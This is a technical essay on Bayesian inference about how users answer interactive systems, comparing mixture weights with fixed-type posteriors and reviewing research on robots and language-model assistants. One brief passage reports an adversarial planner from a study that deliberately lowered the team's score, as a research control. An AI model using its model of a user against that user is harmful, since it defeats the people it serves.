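Kamary and colleagues prove that if the models are clearly distinct and one of them is true, the posterior of the weight converges to the correct end. (If neither is true, it converges to the weight that makes the mixture fit best.) For n observations, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n). At that rate, halving it takes somewhat more than four times as much data. In their abstract, they call the speeds of convergence of the weight and of the posterior probability "quite similar", which is hard to reconcile with the example. If a planning user says "yes" to 90 of 100 questions, the mean of α is 0.95, while the odds in favour of the planning type are more than 10³⁴ to 1. They themselves note that the Bayes factor converges exponentially fast when the larger of two nested models is true. They argue for the mixture in that case because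 it can detect slightly smaller differences between the models.

Models are nested when one is a special case of the other. For example, a person with perfect memory is a forgetful person whose decay rate is 0. Data from the simpler model then have two explanations. Either the simpler model has all the weight, or the larger model has some weight and its extra parameters take the values that reduce it to the simpler model. Which explanation the posterior favors depends on the prior. With a Beta(a₁, a₂) prior on the weight of the simpler model, the posterior concentrates on the simpler model if a₂ is smaller than the number of extra parameters, and moves away from it if a₂ is larger. The theorem doesn't cover the case where they are equal, which includes a flat prior (a₂ = 1) with one extra parameter.

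These theorems assume independent observations. In an interactive session, each question depends on the earlier answers, and so does the planning user's reply. Kamary and colleagues note that the mixture extends easily to dependent data if both models' probabilities are made conditional on what came before. The word-search program does this. But their convergence results don't automatically apply to dependent data. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2019) uses the method to test whether a computer simulation of a physical system needs a correction term. It faces the same problem and gives a way to avoid it under some conditions.

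#### Choosing the prior

Kamary and colleagues recommend a Beta(a₀, a₀) prior with a₀ = 0.5 as the default. This prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the flat prior used for the word-search game, which has a₀ = 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean of α after one "yes" is 0.625 with the default prior and 0.583 with the flat prior. After ten, the means are 0.93 and 0.875. As a₀ approaches 0, the prior concentrates on α = 0 and α = 1, and the mean approaches the fixed-type probability. A designer can use a₀ to express how likely people are to stick to one way of answering. This choice has a large effect when there are only a few responses per user.

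They also suggest reporting the median of the weight, because the mean is pulled towards 0.5, and calibrating the result by simulation. For user models, the designer would simulate sessions with passive users and with planning users, compute the posterior of α for each, and compare the real user's posterior with both groups. This would prevent the misreading of 0.81 described above.

Kamary and colleagues' examples show how much data the method can need. When the data came from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and the rival model was a geometric distribution, the weight of the Poisson model moved close to 1 as the sample grew towards 1,000. Logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve as the passive user model, was much harder to separate from probit regression, which uses a slightly different one. For 200 women tested for diabetes, with body mass index as the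 predictor, the median weight of the logistic model was between 0.35 and 0.46, depending on a₀. They concluded that both models or neither might be suitable, and that the sample might be too small to tell. They then simulated 10,000 observations from a logistic model. The median weight was 0.998 with a₀ = 0.1, but only 0.836 with the recommended 0.5. They say that sensitivity to the prior vanishes as the sample grows, but 10,000 observations were not enough to remove it for models this similar.

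Another example compared a normal distribution with a double-exponential one on data that came from neither. Across 100 simulated datasets, the posterior probability of the normal model ranged from near 0 to near 1, so two samples from the same source could lead to confident but opposite conclusions. The weight stayed away from both 0 and 1. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer the weight when a designer suspects that the correct model is not among the candidates.

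### Learning a strategy and a goal together

Robotics researchers have worked on the same problem with the fixed-type assumption. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a robot that learns a goal from a person without knowing the person's *teaching strategy*, which is the paper's term for a user model. They compare three approaches:

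- The robot assumes one strategy for everybody.
- The robot gives each strategy a prior probability and averages over them, but never changes those probabilities.
- The robot keeps a joint belief over strategies and goals and updates it after every action.

Averaging with unchanging probabilities is the same as the mixture with α held at its starting value. The joint belief is a fixed-type posterior because Losey and O'Malley assume that each person keeps the same strategy throughout, though they suggest a forgetting factor for people who change. The word-search program falls between these two approaches because it learns α but lets every answer come from either model.

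For the example with a known goal, the approaches make these predictions after ten "yes" answers:

| Approach | Probability that the planning model produces the next answer | Predicted probability of another "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a passive user | 0 | 0.30 |
| Unchanging belief, half and half | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Learn α from a flat prior | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Learn the user's type | 0.99998 | 0.90 |

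Losey and O'Malley first tested their three approaches on a simulated sorting task. A robot must sort ten screws into short and long without knowing where the person draws the line. At each step, the person points to one screw that counts as short. Some people choose a screw close to the dividing line, which is very informative, though they do so imprecisely. Others choose any short screw at random. If the robot assumes the informative strategy but the person is choosing at random, it tends to put the line too low, because it treats a randomly chosen short screw as close to the line.

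Each result is the mean over 100,000 simulated people. When the two strategies were equally common and the robot knew this, averaging over them led to fewer mistakes than assuming either one, and updating the joint belief led to fewer still. After a single action, averaging and updating the joint belief gave identical results, because the robot had not yet been able to use what it had learned about the strategy. In another test, 90% of people used the informative strategy, but the robot started with equal probabilities. A robot that never changed those probabilities did worse than one that assumed the informative strategy. A robot that updated the joint belief overcame the wrong prior, and its performance approached that of an ideal robot that knew each person's strategy.

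A larger simulation, set on a grid of 64 squares, used continuous ranges of goals and strategies. Each square had some combination of 4, 8 or 16 features, and a goal was a set of weights for how rewarding each feature was. The simulated person showed the robot which way to move from every square. A strategy was a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the person's demonstration leaned towards neighbouring squares with high rewards, and at −1 towards squares with low rewards. Losey and O'Malley also varied how reliably people picked the best move by setting a parameter that works like β to 5, 10 or 20. They simulated 100 people for each of the nine pairings of feature count and reliability.

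The joint learner lost significantly less reward than robots that assumed a strategy of −1 or 1 in all nine combinations. It also estimated the goal more accurately in eight of them. In the ninth, with 16 features and the least reliable people, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the robot that assumed 1. These comparisons make joint learning look better than it might in practice, because the two fixed assumptions were the extremes of the range. The usual assumption in this kind of research is a strategy of 0, which would have been closer to most of the simulated people, but Losey and O'Malley did not include it in this comparison.

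The robot was worse at identifying the strategy when people were most reliable. At a reliability of 20, people with different positive strategies gave nearly the same demonstrations, so the robot could not tell them apart. In a follow-up test, some of the people's moves were completely random, which none of the candidate strategies allowed for. The error in the estimated strategy grew with the share of random moves, but the joint learner still lost about as little reward as the ideal robot. An inaccurate belief about how a person answers can therefore be harmless if the system still gets the goal roughly right, at least when the unexplained behaviour is random noise with no consistent direction.

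Losey and O'Malley also reversed the roles, so that the robot was the teacher. It moved towards a cup or a plate and tried to make clear which was its goal, without knowing whether the person learned better from direct movements or exaggerated ones. Even when the robot began with the wrong probabilities for the two kinds of learner, it was teaching as well as an ideal robot after about five steps. It improved this quickly in large part because the simulated person reported their exact belief about the robot's goal after every movement, which gives far more information than a "yes" or "no". None of these experiments had human participants, so they show that the updating works when people behave roughly as the candidate models predict, but not how often real people do.

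### Questions that reveal nothing about α

In the mixture likelihood, α multiplies the difference between the planning probability and the passive probability, so it drops out when the two are equal. More precisely, let p be the probability that the planning model gives to the answer observed and q the probability that the passive model gives. Starting from a flat prior with the goal known, the mean of α after one answer is

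0.5 + (p − q) / (6 × (p + q))

If the probabilities of a "yes" are 0.9 and 0.3, a "yes" raises the mean by 0.083. A "no" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 and lowers the mean by 0.125, so it is more informative, though a planning user would rarely give it. If the target is "tennis", the probabilities of a "yes" to "racket" are 0.95 and 0.90, and a "yes" raises the mean by less than 0.005. No single answer can move the mean by more than 1/6.

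A mean of 0.5 after a long session can therefore have two causes. The person may plan about half of their answers, in which case the posterior will be narrow, or the system may have asked only questions on which the candidates agree, in which case the posterior will be as wide as the prior.

When the goal is unknown, the candidates' predictions also have to differ in a way that a different goal can't explain. For example, a "yes" to "racket" can be explained by the goal being "tennis". So the system will often learn α late, once it has a good idea of the goal.

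By then, however, the disagreement between the candidates may be misleading. The copy of the system inside the planning model may have nearly settled on a target, so one more answer barely changes the average score of the next item. If the average scores after "yes" and after "no" differ by only 0.01, a planning user with a β of 20 says "yes" with probability 0.55, even when the current word is the target. A passive user would say "yes" to the target with probability 0.98. Someone who steered the program skilfully at first and then simply answered "yes" to the right word would therefore look increasingly passive.

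## Choosing actions while the user model is uncertain

What a system should do next depends on its posterior over user models, the value of each action under each model, and the downsides of learning more before acting.

Suppose the word-search program can take a shortcut that relies on the person's next answer. If the person plans that answer, the shortcut gains 10 points. If they simply report relevance, it loses 30. The program can instead ask an ordinary question first, at a cost of 1 point. If p is the probability that the person will plan the next answer, the expected value of the shortcut is

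10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is better than −1 when p is above 0.725.

Suppose a planning user answers "yes" to each question with probability 0.9 and a passive user with probability 0.3. After one "yes", the fixed-type posterior is 0.75, so the shortcut is worth 0 and the program should take it. Under the mixture, the mean of α is 0.583, so the shortcut is worth −6.7 and the program should ask another question. If the user keeps answering "yes", the mean is 0.71 after three answers and 0.753 after four, so a program that uses the mixture asks three more questions before it takes the shortcut.

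The two numbers differ only because of the assumption about whether people stick to one way of answering, so that assumption alone determines what the program does here.

### Acting, asking and sampling

The comparison above uses the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the action's payoffs under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. But it counts asking only as a loss of 1 point and leaves out the benefit of an answer that leads to a better decision. To include this benefit, suppose the program can also stop, at no gain or loss, and that it looks one answer ahead.

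Under the fixed-type posterior, the person will say "yes" to a second question of the same kind with probability 0.75. A "yes" would raise the probability of a planning user to 0.9, and the shortcut would then be worth 6. A "no" would lower the probability to 0.3, and the program would stop. Asking is therefore worth 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5.

| Belief after one "yes" | Take the shortcut | Ask once more | Stop |
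|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed type | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mixture | −6.7 | −1 | 0 |

Once the program counts what it might learn, asking is also the better choice under the fixed-type posterior until the person has said "yes" three times in a row. Under the mixture, the program should stop asking. A second "yes" would raise the mean of α only to 0.65, which is too low to justify the shortcut. The program would need at least three "yes" answers beyond the first to justify it. Asking up to three more questions and stopping at the first "no" would use up 2.1 points on average, but even exact knowledge of α would be worth only 1.8. The questions would be worth more if the program could use the answers in many later decisions about the same person.

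Some systems choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. This is a natural way to separate candidate user models because it favours questions on which their predictions differ. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that information gain ignores how the answer will affect the task. With the mixture in the table, for example, another answer would teach the program something about α but would not change its decision.

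Thompson sampling, which acts on a single random draw from the posterior, avoids these calculations. With the fixed-type posterior, the program would draw "planning user" three times out of four and take the shortcut. With the mixture, it would draw a value of α above 0.75 about a third of the time and take the shortcut despite an expected loss of 6.7.

Thompson sampling is therefore a poor rule for a single decision with a large possible loss. It works better in a long run of small decisions, where an unlucky draw does little harm and the user's response to it corrects the belief. Word search is like this, because each word the program shows is a guess at the target, and the user's answer gives information about the target. In the simulations by Peltola and colleagues, the program sampled only θ, so the belief about α affected the choice of word only by changing what the program inferred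 about θ from earlier answers.

### What the word-search experiments found

Peltola and colleagues ran 100 replications. In each, they drew 100 words at random from a set of 10,000, picked one as the target, and let the program ask 30 questions. Every pairing of simulated user and program in a replication started from the same word. The planning users looked one word ahead with a β of 20.

The researchers measured the total relevance of the words that the program showed, which they call the cumulative reward. They also measured the probability that the program would put two randomly chosen words in the right order of relevance. This probability is 0.5 for a program that has learned nothing.

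| Simulated user | Program's user model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | The standard system, used for comparison |
| Planning | Passive | Slightly better when few words were relevant |
| Planning | Planning | Markedly better |
| Passive | Planning | Markedly worse |
| Planning | Mixture | Close to planning user with planning model |
| Passive | Mixture | Close to passive user with passive model |

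The mixture kept most of the benefit of expecting planning without the harm to passive users. The pattern was similar with 500 words to choose from and with two other datasets, of wines and leaves. Planning users did worse when the researchers lowered β to 10 or 5, because they then picked the worse answer more often.

Every simulated user in these tests followed one of the program's two models exactly. The tests therefore show that the mixture protects against choosing the wrong model when the other is right, but not what happens when a person fits neither.

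The study with ten university researchers partly tests that, since nobody designed the participants to fit a model. Each person played with two programs, one using the passive model and the other using the mixture. Peltola and colleagues randomised the order of the programs and did not tell participants which one they were using. They also replaced Thompson sampling with *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a rule that picks the item with the highest optimistic estimate of its relevance. UCB makes the sequence of questions less random, so the two programs are easier to compare with so few people.

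Participants earned a higher average cumulative reward with the mixture. The difference was statistically significant after 12 of the 15 questions (p < 0.01 in a paired test across the ten people).

Before the game, each participant had also rated how relevant every word was to every other word, from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings to generate the answers that the person would have given by simply reporting relevance. The generated answers led to lower rewards than the real answers did with either program. This suggests that people changed how they answered once they were interacting with a program, although a rating out of 100 and a quick "yes" or "no" could differ for other reasons.

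The reason the mixture did better is less clear. Peltola and colleagues did not test a program that assumed everyone plans (α = 1), so the study cannot show that learning α was better than fixing it at 1. They also did not report the posterior of α for any participant, which would have shown whether the program inferred that people were planning and whether its estimates differed between them. They write that they cannot convincingly conclude that the improvement came from users having useful mental models of the system.

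Another possible explanation is that the mixture helped by making the program more tolerant of odd answers, which could happen even if nobody was planning. The program calculated relevance from word vectors, lists of numbers derived from how words appear in news articles, and people may judge relevance differently. When the passive model assigns a very low probability to someone's answer, the planning part of the mixture may assign it a moderate one, so the answer has less effect on the program's belief about the target. Reporting α would not fully settle this, because the tolerance would also raise α, but a program with a simple allowance for random answers would have been a useful comparison.

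### Advice that people may not follow

In the word-search game, the program chooses the next word, but many assistants can only make suggestions and leave the decision to the person. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that such an assistant can make a person worse off by recommending the best possible plan. In the paper's model, the user follows a suggestion with probability α and otherwise acts on habit. This probability plays the same role as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence level, but here the assistant has to learn both α and the habits.

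The example has two steps. Going left at the start ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user working alone goes left at the start. If they reached the second choice, they would pick a direction at random.

Suppose the assistant recommends going right both times. With probability 1 − α, the user ignores the first suggestion, goes left and gets 0.5. With probability α, they go right and face the second choice. There they follow the advice with probability α and earn 1, or choose at random, which is worth 0 on average. The expected return is

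(1 − α)/2 + α²

At an α of 0.25, the user's expected reward is 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, which is the lowest point of the curve and less than the 0.5 the user gets alone. The advice helps only if α is above 0.5, because a user who follows the first suggestion and ignores the second has given up a safe reward for a coin toss. For a user with a lower α, the assistant should suggest going left.

If the assistant knows α and the user's habits, it can calculate the best advice by treating the user's possible refusal as part of the environment. Dieckow and Murena prove that the resulting policy never does worse on average than the user alone. To help someone it knows nothing about, their assistant repeats these steps:

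1. Draw several possible users from the current belief, each with particular habits and a particular α.
2. Work out the best advice for each of them, or retrieve it from a store of earlier solutions.
3. Average the resulting policies and draw a suggestion from the average.
4. Observe what the real user does and update the belief about α and the habits.

Drawing a suggestion from the average gives the same probabilities as picking one of the imagined users at random and advising that user. The rule is therefore a form of Thompson sampling, and it carries the same risk when a single piece of bad advice does serious harm.

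The update uses a mixture like the one for passive and planning users:

P(action) = α × (1 if the action matches the suggestion, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × P(action | habit)

If the action doesn't match the suggestion, the user must have acted on habit. A match is ambiguous. Suppose α is 0.25 and the user would take the suggested action out of habit half the time. When the assistant sees that action, the probability that the user was following the advice is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 0.4. If the user would always have taken that action anyway, the match is no evidence about α, so an assistant that only makes such suggestions will never learn whether the user follows its advice.

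Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated users who were trying to reach a target on a grid while landmarks attracted or repelled them. With known users and 20 random arrangements of these preferences, advice adapted to the user gave higher and less variable returns than the best plan for the task, especially when α was low. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated α. The two-step example shows one reason to worry about overestimates, which can leave the user worse off than having no help. If the assistant underestimates α, it suggests going left, and the user may miss a better result but still gets 0.5, which is no worse than without help.

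When the assistant had to learn about the user, the researchers tested it in a hand-designed environment with strongly repellent areas. For values of α up to 0.3, the assistant did significantly better than one that recommended the best plan for the task, and it matched one that knew the user's true parameters. With a user who acted at random, it did about as well as the assistant that recommended the best plan. In another test, users became less willing to follow advice over time, and the assistant could choose to suggest nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for when they mattered most.

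These results make a good case for modelling whether people will follow advice, but they come from a toy environment with no human participants. Calculating a new policy for each imagined user would also be slow in a larger task.

#### A study of compliance with people

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a related method on people. Each participant steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake, a 64-square grid with holes and slippery patches. The robot's information about which squares were slippery was right 75% of the time everywhere, while the person's was right 90% of the time in clear areas and 40% in fog. The robot could allow the person's move, block it, or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation. The person could then accept or resist the intervention.

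The method, Bayes-POMCP, represents its belief about the person's willingness to comply as a set of Beta distributions, the same family that Peltola and colleagues use for α, and updates them after each move. To choose an action, the robot simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each one, it draws a level of compliance from the belief, predicts whether the person will go along with the intervention, and updates the simulated belief as play continues. It then picks the action with the best average result. This comes closer to maximising expected value over the whole game than Thompson sampling, because the robot averages over many draws and takes into account what it will learn later.

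In a first study with 30 people, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene, and only the style of intervention varied. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants ranked taking control without an explanation as their least preferred style. They preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why. A robot that maximised the game score alone might therefore choose actions that make people stop using it. Every decision rule in this section has the same limit, because maximising expected value ignores anything left out of the definition of value.

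A second study recruited 28 new participants and kept data from 25 after exclusions. It compared Bayes-POMCP with the fixed rule and with an adversarial version of Bayes-POMCP that tried to minimize the team's score. Teams scored significantly higher with Bayes-POMCP than with the fixed rule, and people rated it higher for trust and likeability. Seventeen of the 25 preferred it to the alternatives, five preferred the fixed rule, and three did not answer. The adversarial version kept people from the goal, which shows that a system can also use a good model of compliance against the user.

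The study with people does not isolate the benefit of learning about compliance, because Bayes-POMCP also planned further ahead than the fixed rule. Bayes-POMCP did better than a planner that had no model of the person, but Natarajan and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated users. The participants came from one university campus and played just two rounds with each robot. The analysis of preferences in the second study had low statistical power, at 0.58, so a study of this size would miss a real effect of the estimated size about four times in ten.

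### Actions that test the user

A system can also learn about a person by doing something and watching the reaction. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea for robots when most methods for estimating people's goals and preferences relied on passive observation. In the main example, a self-driving car edges towards another driver's lane to learn about that person's driving style. In simulations and a study with people, the car learned significantly more this way than by just watching.

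*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains that the manoeuvre works because an attentive driver brakes, while a distracted one carries on. The two candidate models make nearly the same prediction while the cars stay in their lanes, but differ once one car moves over. The robot chooses its action by adding the expected information gain to the reward it expects under its current estimate of the person. This is a practical substitute for calculating the full value of information, but someone has to choose how much to weight the information gain.

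The same paper notes that people may behave differently when they know a robot is trying to learn from them. A driver who recognises the manoeuvre as a test might discourage it by refusing to brake. The robot would then conclude that an attentive driver was distracted, an error similar to mistaking a planning user for a passive one.

Testing people on the road can also be dangerous. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) compared robot cars in two sets of driving scenarios. In the first, the robot was far enough away or slow enough to test the other driver safely. A robot that explored began to change lanes or accelerate, and went ahead if the other driver slowed down, while a robot that did not explore had to wait. In the second, the robot was close to the other car and moving fast. An exploring robot without guidance still tried to cross or change lanes,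 which could cause a near miss. A robot with guidance waited and had significantly fewer near misses. In the shortcut example, this would mean that the penalty for asking is sometimes 1 and sometimes much more, so a robot that always gives information the same weight will ask at the wrong moments.

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the aim from one person to groups. The robot must predict how several people will react to the same action and whether those reactions will help it tell their states apart.

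#### Suggestions that the user will probably reject

A suggestion can be a test as well. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that proposes changes to a piece of work, such as edits to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. The user may reject a good change because it is too big to check. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

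σ(κ × [gain in value − ρ × difficulty of checking])

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the passive user model. The parameter κ measures how decisively the user responds, much as β does, and ρ measures how much the effort of checking a change discourages the user from accepting it. The user may therefore reject a change because they don't want it or because they can't easily evaluate it, and the assistant has to learn which.

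A proposed change reveals little about ρ if it is so small that almost any user can check it, or so large that almost any user will reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size is one at which the user is more likely to reject the change than accept it.

In the illustration, a change of size t has a gain of t and a difficulty of t², with κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. The most informative change has a size of about 3, which the user accepts only about 17% of the time. An assistant that tries to maximise acceptance would never learn where the limit is.

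A small simulated task tests whether planning for such information helps. The user prefers one of two goals, and the assistant has two turns. It can suggest a goal directly, which is worth 5 to the user if the goal is the preferred one and 4 if it is not. Or it can first suggest an intermediate step towards one of the goals, which is worth 1 if the direction is right and −3 if it is wrong. The user's response to this step reveals which goal they prefer.

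An assistant that looked only one step ahead always went straight to a goal, and found the right one in 55% of 200 runs. Looking two steps ahead made almost no difference (55.5%) if the assistant evaluated the second step with its current belief. An assistant that also predicted how each possible response would change its belief always started with the intermediate step and found the right goal in 81.5% of runs. So the improvement came from anticipating the change in belief. However, the average value to the user rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong goal in this task was nearly as good as the right one.

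In a longer task with four possible goals, the same planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the user but looked only one step ahead. An assistant that knew the user's parameters succeeded in 99%. The planner outperformed the simpler assistants only when large changes were hard to check and small, generic improvements were not enough. When checking was easier, it did no better and sometimes did worse. All the users were simulated and followed the assistant's response model, so the results show when this kind of planning could help, but not how often real users are in that situation.

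### Language-model assistants with explicit beliefs

*BED-LLM* (2025) reports that relying on a language model to draw the right conclusions from the conversation in its context often fails, because the model's stated beliefs can contradict answers the user has already given. This is a reason for an assistant to store its beliefs separately, as a list of weighted hypotheses, and to use that list when choosing what to ask.

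Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant of this kind. Given an ambiguous request, a language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, the assistant then simulates how a user with one of the proposed intentions would answer, updates its belief, and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks only if the expected benefit, minus the effort of reading and answering the question, is greater than the value of acting now.

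The calculation also covers what happens if the assistant acts and gets it wrong. When the user can easily correct a mistake, the assistant can learn what the user wants by acting, so it may not need to ask first. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers, while the other methods needed more.

On a benchmark of ambiguous questions, using GPT-5.4-mini and with no corrections allowed, REVOIR answered about as well as two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, but those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On a benchmark of household tasks such as making breakfast, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and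 asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR, so asking more questions did not ensure that an assistant used the answers well.

Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, they asked very few clarifying questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to work out an answer. The tests used small or older models, so this may not hold for the strongest current ones.

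Language models played the users in these experiments. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a different user model from the one that produced the responses, which makes the test more realistic than one with a perfect match. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether a user would accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But the assistant was uncertain only about what the user wanted. It had one fixed model of how people respond, in which they answer the question they are asked and correct an answer that misses their intention. Its hypotheses did not include a user who exaggerates to steer the assistant.

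Other recent work makes a similar choice. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), an assistant recommends flights and learns how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each round, it receives the user's favourite flight and updates its belief, which becomes the prior for the next recommendation. The user is passive, since their choice always reveals their true favourite. *BayesBench* (2026) tests beliefs about types of user more directly. A language model receives a person's film ratings one at a time and, after each, guesses which of four profiles the person matches. In one version, the model's previous guess stays in the conversation, so an early mistake could influence later guesses. The profiles describe tastes, though, and each rating is treated as an honest report of them.

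*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a method in which the assistant keeps several descriptions of what a distressed person may need, such as practical advice or someone to listen. For each description, it instructs a language model to act as a user with that need, and measures how probable the person's actual reply is under that instruction. Each description thus serves as a user model, and a designer could adapt the method by writing descriptions that also differ in how people respond. The score is averaged per token (a word or part of a word), so a long, revealing reply counts no more than a short one. Bayes' rule would use the total, so the assistant's belief would change faster, including in the wrong direction if all the descriptions were wrong.

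## What the posterior does when every candidate is wrong

Bayes' rule moves probability between the candidates it starts with and never adds a new one. As Fudenberg and Lanzani point out in *Which misspecifications persist* (2023), a purely Bayesian learner can never come to believe in a process that its prior ruled out. If the user's real way of answering is not among the candidates, such a learner therefore cannot learn it from the user's answers.

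Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, work out what a learner can count on when it is. Their learner interacts with other agents and keeps a probability for each of several "types", which are complete rules of behaviour, much like user models. They compare three ways of scoring types against the actions observed so far:

- The product posterior multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to each action. This is the fixed-type posterior.
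- The sum posterior adds those probabilities up, so that it can recognise an agent who switches between types.
- The correlated posterior does the same for combinations of types, for cases where one agent's type depends on another's.

If the other agent keeps one type throughout and every candidate type starts with positive probability, the product posterior eventually predicts the agent's behaviour to any desired accuracy, but it may never identify the type. In one example, two types differ only in how readily they turn hostile after a provocation, and both then stay hostile forever. Once the agent has turned hostile, its behaviour is the same under either type, so the learner can't distinguish them.

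The product posterior can fail when the agent switches between types. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the agent switches between them at random. After one A and one B, both types have probability zero and the posterior is undefined. The sum posterior handles this case correctly, but Albrecht and colleagues guarantee correct results only if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and never act randomly.

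User models are rarely that tidy. In the earlier question, a planning user says "yes" with probability 0.9 and a passive user with probability 0.3. If someone plans every answer, the planning model gives the observed answers an average probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the passive model gives them 0.34. The sum posterior therefore converges to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.34) = 0.71 for planning. If someone never plans, it converges to 0.37. The mixture with a learned α would reach 1 and 0 in these two cases, so it works better for noisy users who may switch.

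Finding the right type doesn't undo the effects of starting with the wrong belief. Albrecht and colleagues ran their learner on 78 simple two-player games with ten candidate types, always including the true one. The learner often identified the true type within three to five rounds. Different priors still produced different long-run payoffs because they led to different opening moves, and the other player had adapted to those by then.

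### Wrong candidates that do no harm

A set of candidates that lacks the true type can still be good enough for the task. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other player alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner has to pick the same side at the same moment. The learner's two candidates are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each correctly predicts only about half of the moves, but both predict "right" for the second move, so the learner succeeds by then whatever it believes.

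Now suppose the learner's only candidate is "right, left, repeated". The learner picks the wrong side every time but still expects to succeed on the next try. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of candidates *critical* if it can trap the learner in a loop like this, where the learner keeps choosing actions it expects to work when a different action actually would.

They compare the learner with an ideal one that always knows the true types. If the set isn't critical, and the learner never picks an action that has no real chance of leading to success, it has some chance of completing any task that the ideal learner has some chance of completing. A much stronger guarantee, that both are equally likely to finish within any given number of steps, holds if the two processes move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities. Checking that condition requires a description of the true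 behaviour, which a designer with wrong candidates lacks.

Their more practical suggestion is to include a candidate that learns the other agent's behaviour from scratch. As this candidate becomes accurate, probability shifts towards it. This should work over a long interaction, but 15 answers in a word-search round would give it very little to learn from.

### The closest candidate wins

To see what happens to the belief itself, we need a measure of how wrong a candidate is. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. It is the average, over the responses the user really gives, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the candidate's probability. For a yes/no question with a true "yes" probability of p and a predicted one of r, this is

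KL = p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

The KL divergence is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise. It determines how the posterior shifts between candidates because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so their logarithms add. Over many answers, the average gap per answer between two candidates' log-likelihoods approaches the difference between their divergences. After n answers, the odds in favour of the worse candidate have shrunk by a factor of roughly e to the power of n times that difference.

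Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established the general result that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate or candidates with the smallest divergence. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version in which the probability of everything else falls exponentially. Both results hold however large the smallest divergence is, so the posterior becomes just as concentrated on a poor description of the user as on a perfect one.

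Suppose a user says "yes" half the time to the question above.

| Candidate | Predicted rate of "yes" | KL divergence from the real rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.3 | 0.087 |
| Planning | 0.9 | 0.511 |

The difference is 0.424 per answer. After 100 answers, 50 of them "yes", the fixed-type odds for the planning model are e^(−42.4), or about 4 in 10^19. The system is almost certain that the user is passive. Yet a passive user would say "yes" 50 times or more in only about 2 sessions out of 100,000. The posterior doesn't reflect this because it only compares the candidates with each other, so detecting the problem requires a separate test of fit.

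The posterior can concentrate on a wrong model in far fewer than 100 answers. In a session of 15 answers, the fixed-type probability of "passive" exceeds 0.95 for about 70% of users like this one, and the probability of "planning" exceeds 0.95 for another 6%. For the remaining users, about a quarter, neither probability exceeds 0.95.

#### What the mixture settles on

The mixture predicts "yes" with probability 0.3 + 0.6α, which equals 0.5 when α is 1/3. Its KL divergence is then zero, so the mixture is correctly specified on this question. After 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of α is only about 0.008.

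Someone who plans a third of their answers would produce this α, but so would someone who tosses a coin for every answer or strictly alternates between "yes" and "no". A misspecified mixture shows its error only when the questions vary. Suppose the system also asks a question to which a planning user says "yes" with probability 0.2 and a passive user with probability 0.1. If it asks both questions equally often, the best-fitting α for the coin-tosser rises from 0.33 to about 0.51. The mixture then predicts "yes" 61% of the time for the old question and 15% for the new one, although the coin-tosser still says "yes" half the time to each. The person hasn't changed, but α has, because the best fit of a misspecified mixture depends on which questions the system asks.

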